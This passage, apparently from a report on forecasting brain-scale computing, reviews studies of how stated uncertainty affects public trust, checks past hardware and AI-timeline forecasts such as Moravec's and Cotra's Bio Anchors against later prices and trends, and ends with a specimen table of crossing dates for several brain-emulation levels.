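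When both bands have the same shading, readers may also treat the area where they overlap as the range of crossing dates. Suppose R is 95% likely to lie between 10^14.5 and 10^21.5, with supply as before. The lower edge of the supply band meets the top of the strip for R in 2072, but a crossing that late requires both unusually slow progress and an unusually high requirement. The chance that supply will have reached R is already 97.5% by 2061, so a reader who takes 2072 as the upper end of the 95% range for the crossing date is 11 years too late.

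A good solution is to use the shaded band only for supply and show the requirement as horizontal lines, each labeled with its emulation level or definition. If a requirement has a probability distribution, a small density plot in the right-hand margin can show it without covering the plotted years.

A density plot is especially useful when experts disagree about the same quantity. Correll and Gleicher point out that distributions with one peak and with two can have identical box plots but very different violin plots. For the earlier pair of experts, who centre R on 10^15 and 10^22, a violin plot would show two separate bulges. A gradient strip that is darkest in the middle would draw attention to 10^18.5, a value both experts consider very unlikely.

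If one figure is the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks and the other is the computing needed to emulate the brain, even the two bulges are misleading. The chart needs two labelled lines, each with its own range of dates. Shading between the lines would suggest that intermediate values are possible answers to a single question.

### Does stating uncertainty reduce trust?

Forecasters may worry that wide ranges will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others read the figure with either a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

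The results below combine the four experiments. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Added to the plain figure | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

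A numerical range reduced readers' trust only slightly, while a vague caveat reduced it noticeably more. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have just learned that it is uncertain. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on trust, but it did not make people see the number as uncertain either.

In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimated unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

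Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Ranges again slightly reduced trust in the number (by about 0.11 standard deviations) and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Verbal caveats reduced trust in the number by 0.19 standard deviations and in the source by 0.09. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, included forecasts of the following week's deaths. Ranges had no significant effect on either kind of trust, but caveats still reduced trust in the number.

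These ranges were all far narrower than those for brain emulation. The forecast of weekly deaths ran from 371 to 1,081 a day, a factor of about three, while levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of ten million. Still, readers may not react much to the width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. They suggest that participants lacked the context to tell whether a range was wide. This is another reason to give the width in years as well as in FLOP/s.

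The other difference is that much of the spread in R comes from experts who disagree. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* covered 48 experiments and found that most of the negative effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement or conflict among scientists. These effects seem to be small. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested 2,247 Americans and found that most ways of describing uncertainty had no significant effect, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative one. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement slightly worsened attitudes (*d* = −0.12) but did not affect credibility.

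The most recent paper, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), also found no overall effect across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. An average of zero can still hide differences between readers. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Someone convinced that brain emulation is close might react differently to a wide range than a sceptic would.

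Wording may also create an impression of disagreement. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that terms such as "unlikely" can make readers doubt that scientists agree. Carlsmith's "less than 10%" for a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s is safer and more informative than "unlikely". When two requirements differ only because their targets differ, the caption should name the targets instead of reporting that experts disagree. This describes the spread more accurately, though no experiment has tested whether it protects trust.

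## How published forecasts have fared

Forecasters have published dates for brain-scale computers since the 1970s. A forecast can fail because the hardware comes late, because the estimate of the computing power needed was wrong, or because the hardware comes and the promised machine doesn't. The hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. There is very little evidence about whether the estimates of computing power were right, because nobody has yet built a working emulation of a human brain to compare them with.

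### Moravec's five dates

Hans Moravec made at least five predictions of when brain-scale hardware would arrive. He recalls the early ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) and made the best-known one in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Grace quotes his 2009 revision.

| Made in | Requirement (operations per second) | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
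| Late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | The 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's forecast date slipped by about 40 years between 1974 and 1998, mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. Over that period he raised the computing requirement by two orders of magnitude and cut the budget by about six and a half. In 1974 he assumed that transistors became a hundred times cheaper every ten years, or ten times cheaper every five. At that rate, the combined change of 8.5 orders of magnitude adds about 42 years, so his original trend predicts his later date almost exactly.

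Moravec cut the hardware budget in his forecast because he came to think nobody would pay for the bigger machines. In 1998 he saw no point in tying up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when humans were already plentiful. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. Grace objects that such a machine, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. She puts the threshold near $1 million, which moves the forecast date a bit over a decade earlier.

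Moravec's paper contains a better argument for big budgets. He predicted that large factory computers would train a robot's software once and then copy the result into huge numbers of robots. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training for much the same reason.

The hardware came roughly on time. By 1998 the top supercomputers had reached 10^12, a little ahead of the date he gave in the late 1970s. He also expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough for his new requirement within a decade. Grace converts that requirement, 10^14 instructions per second, to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and Roadrunner exceeded that about thirtyfold in 2008.

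The answer is less certain for a $1,000 machine. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020. If performance per dollar has grown by 30% a year since then, $1,000 bought 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in about 2024 and will buy 10^14 in about 2029. Both years are in the 2020s, so the 1998 date looks about right, and the 2009 revision may be slightly too late.

Cheap humanlike robots haven't followed, but Moravec allowed time for that. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, two or three decades after the hardware became cheap. A gap that long makes his estimate of the computing power needed very hard to test. If robots rival people in 2045, his date will be right even if they need a thousand times more computing power than he thought.

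### Kurzweil, Hall and Grace

In 2005 Ray Kurzweil estimated that functionally emulating human intelligence would take 10^16 calculations per second. He has long given 2029 as the year machines will reach human level, and he kept that date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. If 10^16 is enough, computing power is no longer the obstacle. In 2020, 10^16 FLOP/s cost about $38 an hour for the processors alone, based on the price of V100 processors spread over three years.

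The engineer J. Storrs Hall gave separate cases for three levels of computing power, each named after a person who defended it, in a 2007 book that he revisited in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute. Marvin Minsky thought existing machines were powerful enough, and Hall put this level at 10^11 operations per second. He put Moravec's level at 10^13.5 and Kurzweil's at 10^16. Assuming that computing power at a given price grows tenfold every four years, he expected $1,000 machines to reach Moravec's level, his own best guess, in about 2020 and Kurzweil's in the late 2020s.

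Two years later, graphics processors offered about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for roughly $500. That was perhaps forty times Hall's 2007 figure per dollar, while his trend predicted a factor of three. The jump came from switching to a different type of processor, which is fast only for programs that can do many calculations at once. Hall concluded that a hobbyist could already nearly afford Moravec's level. Hardware had reached Minsky's level before the book came out, and because Hall blamed the lack of AI on software, no later hardware could have proved him wrong.

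In 2015 Grace estimated the hourly cost of meeting each published computing requirement and when it would fall to $100 an hour, about the price of an expensive human worker. She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. The last column starts from the V100's price in 2020 and uses the slower rate of 30% a year.

| Requirement | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Grace's date for $100 an hour | Date at the slower rate |
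|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 | Already passed |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | Passed by 2020 |
| Roadmap level 4 | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2034 |
| Roadmap level 5 | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2069 |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2095 |

Grace summarised the results as a cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour and a date in a "half-century long haze". A reader can learn little about timing from that summary alone. The range runs from the lowest to the highest of five published figures, with no probabilities attached. It also combines estimates for different targets, since Moravec's figure is for matching what the brain does and the roadmap's are for emulating the brain.

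The uncertainty about the date was of some use in 2015, because it meant nobody could safely assume that a shortage of computing power would hold AI back for decades. As in the roadmap, the choice of requirement mattered most, moving the date by up to 46 years. The five separate rows are even more useful, because each pairs a requirement with a price that anyone can check later. On present trends, the 2027 date for level 4 will be about seven years too early.

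### The roadmap's 2019

Sandberg and Bostrom's most quoted date is 2019, when their supercomputer trendline reaches 10^18 FLOP/s. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to pass that speed on LINPACK, in 2022. A three-year error is good for an eleven-year forecast, but the error is larger once the budget is taken into account. Frontier cost roughly $600 million, and the roadmap's formula gives 2016 for that budget, so the trendline was about six years too optimistic.

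The table's label mistakenly gives $1 million, and for that sum the date will be much later. At the V100's price, $1 million bought about 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020. If that amount grows 30% a year, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2038, close to the 2042 in the roadmap's commodity column.

### Bio Anchors

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, applied the same method to AI. The disputed quantity is the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. It is measured in FLOP (total operations) rather than FLOP/s (operations per second).

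Nobody knows that total, so Cotra took six candidates from biology. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the median for each and the weight she put on it:

| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with the brain's processing power, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
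| Genome | The brain's processing power, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same kind of network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same kind of network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all animals with neurons computed over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

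The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the unadjusted biological estimates span even more. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra's lifetime figure is four orders of magnitude higher, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

To get a date, she pooled the anchors into one distribution and compared it with the computation a developer could afford each year. She assumed that computing prices halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. With these assumptions, she estimated an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded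 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Pooling the anchors made the median insensitive to the extreme ones. The three lowest anchors together have 30% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%, so the median requirement falls around that anchor. A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 instead of 10^41. This hardly changes the median date, because both figures are far above the middle of the distribution.

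Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she now thought that short-horizon training might be enough, which favours the lower estimates of the computing required. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so the probabilities from 2020 and 2022 don't refer to quite the same event.

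### Why 2050 now looks too late

Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's median forecast was about twenty years too late, and that the main error was underestimating growth in the supply of computing. It cites a 2025 report card by John Crox, which found that "effective compute" (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold or so that Cotra had expected.

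Most of the gap comes from algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this to 30% because she thought narrow benchmarks probably improve faster than general ability. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest was already in the paper's figure, probably because progress is slower on an easy, long-studied task than at the frontier.

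When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the rest of the method was sound. That seems too generous, because 2030 is also a forecast, and its agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the anchors.

The faster trend also makes the anchors matter less. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute had grown steadily from there at 3.6-fold a year, it would have reached the lifetime anchor in 2029 and the evolution anchor in 2052. At 10.7-fold a year those dates become about 2025 and 2038, so ten years of disagreement disappear without anyone learning more about the requirement. (Growth that fast may well not last until 2038.)

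By this arithmetic, effective compute has already passed the lifetime anchor, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. That counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. Astral Codex Ten also rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's concerns the feedback a model needs during training, while the other is the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If models trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can do long tasks, that is evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

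Some critics had found the model's weak point early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two rough guesses, mainly that Moore's law would continue but also the algorithm estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key growth rates instead of distributions. He was probably right, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now give.

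Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He argued that a brain's computation doesn't determine how much a very different machine needs, and that some new approach would probably arrive before 2050 and make the calculation irrelevant. His conclusion about dates has held up better than Cotra's, but it is less clear that he was right about the reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, there has been no break with the old approach large enough to count, while some of his defenders cite the models that, since 2024, have reasoned at length before answering as such a break.

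The dispute over the evolution anchor is about whether any amount of computation guarantees success. The blog Cold Takes argues that even the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century, a claim that relies on fewer of Cotra's guesses. Lin replies that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a working one and is small enough to search. If Lin is right, a developer could have as much computing power as evolution used and still not find an intelligent machine.

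### Brain emulation in 2026

Supercomputers can now run simple brain models at human scale. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre has shown that its JUPITER supercomputer can run a spiking network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. LineShine has simulated 86 billion neurons with the same total number of connections, so each neuron has about 1,200 connections instead of 5,000.

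More detailed simulations are much smaller. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, in 2025. It has nearly ten million biophysically realistic neurons and 26 billion synapses. The JUPITER network has about 2,000 times as many neurons.

The main obstacle to emulating a brain is now a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues call brain models "severely data-constrained". Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes, even in a worm. Datasets that cover both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain are exceptionally rare.

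Mapping the wiring of a brain cost about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. For a level 4 emulation, the wiring diagram alone might therefore cost tens of thousands of times as much as the $100 million of processors.

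The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. The Allen Institute expects emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly within three to eight years. Its estimate of a few decades for a human emulation depends on inferring what neurons do from their wiring and on having an entire data centre of computing power.

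The roadmap's hardware date was a few years too early for the top machines and will be about two decades too early for a $1 million machine. Its estimate of the computing that level 4 requires is still untested. Nobody has yet used such hardware to emulate a brain, mostly because the necessary data are missing.

### AI forecasts in 2026

Forecasts of human-level AI now rely less on estimates about the brain, but forecasters still have to choose the level a trend must reach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to estimate when AI would fully automate coding from the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. In August they added two other ways to set the level, one based on AI companies' revenue and the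 other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

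Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, they derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI's share stays at 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, which is a wide range for forecasting a date only months away.

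Outsiders can't check the estimate the way they can check computer prices. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Cotra, now at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more and better evidence.

Other writers are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and so overstate what AI can do in practice. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict.

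### What would count as reaching the level

Even the hardware part of these forecasts is hard to score, because few of them define the measurement. The roadmap, for example, gave 2019 as the date for 10^18 FLOP/s. Summit, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, ran a genomics program above that speed in low-precision arithmetic in 2018, which would make the forecast a year too late. Frontier passed it in 64-bit arithmetic in 2022, which would make the forecast three years too early. LineShine sustained only 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in an actual brain simulation in 2026, so by that measure the target has yet to be reached.

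The requirement is harder to score because a failed emulation would prove much less than a successful one. An emulation that worked at level 4 would prove that level 4 is enough, but a failure could mean that the level is too simple or that the scan was poor. Even many failures might therefore not rule out a high or a low estimate of R.

The field has no standard test for whether an emulation works. Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum properties for a model to count as an emulation, including a complete and accurate wiring diagram, several compartments per neuron, and connections that grow and disappear. They treat faithfulness to the original brain as a separate question. LineShine's simulation meets their threshold for a whole brain, which is at least 90% of the neurons. It fails the other criteria because its wiring is random, its neurons are single points and its synapses never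 change. The simulation would therefore have fulfilled a forecast of a "human-scale brain simulation by 2026", but not a forecast of an emulation.

The AI forecasts have the same problem. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, which people may recognise only years later. Lifland and colleagues define their research milestone by whether a company would rather have only AI researchers or only the best human researchers, working without AI. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so someone will have to guess which they would prefer.

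Probabilities help only once the event has a fixed definition. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If transformative AI arrives before 2030, Cotra's 8% from 2020 scores 0.85 and her 15% from 2022 scores 0.72. If it doesn't, they score 0.006 and 0.02. But the 2022 forecast set a lower bar for transformative AI, so an AI that met only that bar would count as the event for the 2022 forecast but not for the 2020 one.

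Kurzweil is one forecaster who agreed in advance on how his forecast would be judged. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, three judges each question the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. Kurzweil wins if the computer passes, whether it needs 10^16 calculations per second or a million times more.

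## What a report should state, with a worked example

Most forecasts of brain-scale computing, unlike Kurzweil's bet, give a date without a fixed target or a stated budget. Environmental modellers, climate scientists and food-safety assessors also have to publish numbers that experts dispute, and have developed rules for doing so.

### NUSAP

In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation that gives every quantity five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (NUSAP). The assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree records how people arrived at it. In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues applied the notation to Dutch estimates of solvent emissions from paint. They scored the pedigree of each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

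- proxy, or how closely the thing measured stands for the thing of interest
- empirical basis, from crude speculation to large samples of direct measurements
- method, from no visible rigour to the best available practice
- validation against independent measurements

The computing power for a level 5 (electrophysiological) emulation might look like this:

| Entry | Level 5 requirement |
|---|---|
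| Numeral | 10^21 |
| Unit | FLOP/s, for an emulation that runs in real time |
| Spread | 10^17 with one compartment per neuron, 10^21 with 10^4 |
| Assessment | Low reliability; no probability available for the range |
| Pedigree | Proxy 1, empirical basis 1, method 2, validation 0 |

These scores are illustrative, and a panel of neuroscientists might choose others. The proxy score is 1 because peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast a brain simulation runs, and the validation score is 0 because nobody has run a model of this size. The estimate in the paint study of how much thinner do-it-yourself painters use got the same four scores.

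The pedigree is useful because a narrow spread can rest on weak evidence, as Sharma's range for the brain does. Van der Sluijs and colleagues look for inputs that combine weak evidence with a large effect on the result. R is one of these inputs in a brain-computing forecast.

They also average the four scores into a single strength between 0 and 1, which seems less useful. One of their sales figures had a strength of 0.7 despite scoring 0 for validation, so a forecaster should report all four scores.

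### The IPCC's guidance

Climate scientists rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how these ratings lead to a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is a qualitative judgement, not a probability. When authors can quantify the uncertainty, they may also use a likelihood term with a fixed meaning, such as "likely" for 66% to 100%.

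How much the authors should claim depends on how well they know the quantity. If the quantity is ambiguous, they should rate only the evidence and agreement, without giving a confidence level. If they know its order of magnitude, they can usually add a confidence level, and they should also rate any assumption that strongly affects the result.

"The computing power of the brain" is ambiguous in this sense, but there is at least an order-of-magnitude estimate of the computing power a real-time level 5 emulation needs. A forecaster can therefore say more about R by naming the emulation level, without any new neuroscience.

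Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. Every crossing date for an emulation level is conditional on that level being detailed enough. For a spiking network, the evidence about how much computing it needs is much better than the evidence that it would behave like the brain it copies. A single grade covering both would make the date look better supported than it is.

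*Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the scheme inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between its three scales remain unclear. A forecaster who borrows the scheme should probably keep only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and give probabilities as numbers.

### EFSA's guidance

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) has the most practical rules for wording. Under these rules, assessors should attach a probability to every range, because a range without one has no defined meaning. The familiar range of 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s has no probability attached. Assessors who can't give a probability should say so.

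They also prefer "central estimate" to "best estimate", with a note on whether it is a mean, a median or the most likely value. For general readers, they recommend stating how certain the experts are of the more likely outcome. Carlsmith's estimate of a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10^21 FLOP/s would become "more than 90% certain that 10^21 is enough".

They also warn that readers can mistake the experts' degree of certainty for the percentage of experts who agree. This applies to the 2007 workshop on brain emulation, where most participants favored levels 4 to 6. The size of that majority doesn't measure how probable those levels are.

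### What readers make of "very likely"

Forecasters often use words instead of probabilities, and readers interpret the words very differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability was intended. Some participants saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

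| Term | IPCC meaning | Median answer without numbers in the text | Median answer with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the typical reader didn't distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly, but putting numbers in the sentence itself reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

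A larger study, with almost 11,000 responses across 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same pattern (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). When readers saw only the words, 19% of answers for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely" matched the IPCC's meaning. Adding the numerical range raised these shares to 37% and 32%. Across all the terms, agreement rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

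Printing the right numerical range next to the word clearly helps, but most answers were still wrong. According to Fordham University's summary of the study, the vast majority of participants took one "very likely" sentence to mean around 70%. Giving only the number may work even better, though neither study tested that.

Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO. The US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities* define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, while the IPCC sets the upper limit at 10%.

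Forecasts can also be unclear because they describe the event vaguely. Budescu and colleagues point out that people who disagree about whether a large and abrupt change in ocean currents is "very unlikely" may actually disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. In the forecast "Brain-scale computing is very likely by 2040", neither "brain-scale computing" nor "very likely" has a fixed meaning.

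### A specimen report

The specimen forecasts when $100 million of processors will provide enough computing power for each of four definitions of a brain-scale computer.

At the V100's price, $100 million bought about 10^18 FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic in 2020. If performance per dollar has improved by 30% a year since then, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, supply at the start of 2027 is

10^18 × 1.3^6.3 ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

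This figure is extrapolated from an old price, and a forecaster with a current supplier quote should use that instead. A factor-of-two error would move the future dates by two or three years. As a rough check, the two largest AI sites provide about 2 × 10^21 operations per second for tens of billions of dollars, which is the same order of magnitude per dollar.

The slow trend continues at 30% a year, which is tenfold growth every 8.8 years. The fast trend grows tenfold every 5.6 years, the roadmap's long-run figure for instructions per second per dollar. Both trends assume a fixed budget, so the faster growth of AI-chip sales doesn't apply.

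For level 5, the crossing dates are

slow: 2027 + 8.8 × log10(10^21 / (5 × 10^18)) = 2027 + 8.8 × 2.3 ≈ 2047

fast: 2027 + 5.6 × 2.3 ≈ 2040

Level 4 is 0.3 orders of magnitude away and level 6 is 6.3, and the same formula gives their dates.

| Definition | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Unit and precision | Budget | Trend (years per tenfold gain) | Date on slow trend | Date on fast trend | Quality of evidence |
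|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance: can do any task a human brain can | 10^15 (over 50% certain to be enough) | Peak speed, 16-bit; 8-bit may do | $100 million | 8.8 or 5.6 | **Reached by 2008** | **Reached by 2008** | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| Spiking network (level 4) | 10^19 | Peak speed, 16-bit | $100 million | 8.8 or 5.6 | 2030 | 2029 | Cost: medium. That it is detailed enough: limited |
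| Electrophysiology (level 5) | 10^21 | Peak speed, 16-bit | $100 million | 8.8 or 5.6 | 2047 | 2040 | Cost: limited. That it is detailed enough: limited |
| Metabolome (level 6, which adds the cells' small molecules) | 10^25 | Peak speed, 16-bit assumed | $100 million | 8.8 or 5.6 | 2082 | 2062 | Cost: limited. That it is necessary: limited |

The budget and trend are the same in every row, but they are worth repeating because people copy single rows.

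The date in the first row is Roadrunner's, so it is observed rather than extrapolated. If the brain's tasks need 10^21, the dates in that row become 2040 and 2047. The row also covers only the computation needed to run an existing system. Carlsmith notes that training can take far more. For example, one image classifier used about a billion times as many operations in training as it needs to label one image.

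The requirements for levels 4 and 5 are the roadmap's figures with the arithmetic corrected. With the published figure of 10^18, level 4 would count as already reached, so correcting the multiplication moves its date from the past to the future. Level 4 could also count as already reached if the emulation used an event-driven program.

A note under the table should say that the future dates assume the program uses the processors' full speed. If it reaches only 1% of that speed, as the whole-brain simulation on LineShine did, the dates move 11 to 18 years later. A second note should say that a budget of $1 billion would move the table's dates six to nine years earlier, and that the date for level 4 would then already have passed.

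The example should also state what evidence would change it. Sandberg and Bostrom quote the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who proposed that designers of an untested technology list their untested assumptions, along with experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. Here the main assumption is the level of detail. If a level 4 emulation of a fruit fly behaved like the original fly across many situations, the case for the second row would be much stronger.

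The summary sentence could be:

> Since 2008, it has been possible to buy processors for $100 million that are more than 50% likely to be powerful enough for a human brain's tasks. Processors that can emulate a brain in real time should be available at that price in 2029 or 2030 if a spiking network is detailed enough, in the 2040s if the emulation also needs the electrical state of each part of each neuron, and between the 2060s and the 2080s if it needs the cells' chemistry as well.

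That sentence is long because each "if" changes the date. The table gives exact years so that readers can check the arithmetic, but the sentence rounds the later ones to decades because the evidence doesn't support more precision. The example gives no probabilities for the three emulation levels because the only ones available come from an informal poll and Sandberg's guesses. A forecaster who is willing to give weights should add them to the table as another column.

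The chart would have years from 2005 to 2090 along the bottom and a logarithmic vertical axis from 10^12 to 10^26 FLOP/s, labelled in powers of ten. Two supply lines, one for each trend, would start at 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2027, and each definition would have a labelled horizontal line. On each of the three emulation lines, a thick bar would run from the fast-trend date to the slow-trend date, with the years printed at its ends.

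Roadrunner appears as a separate hollow point, because its speed is for 64-bit arithmetic. The caption could read:

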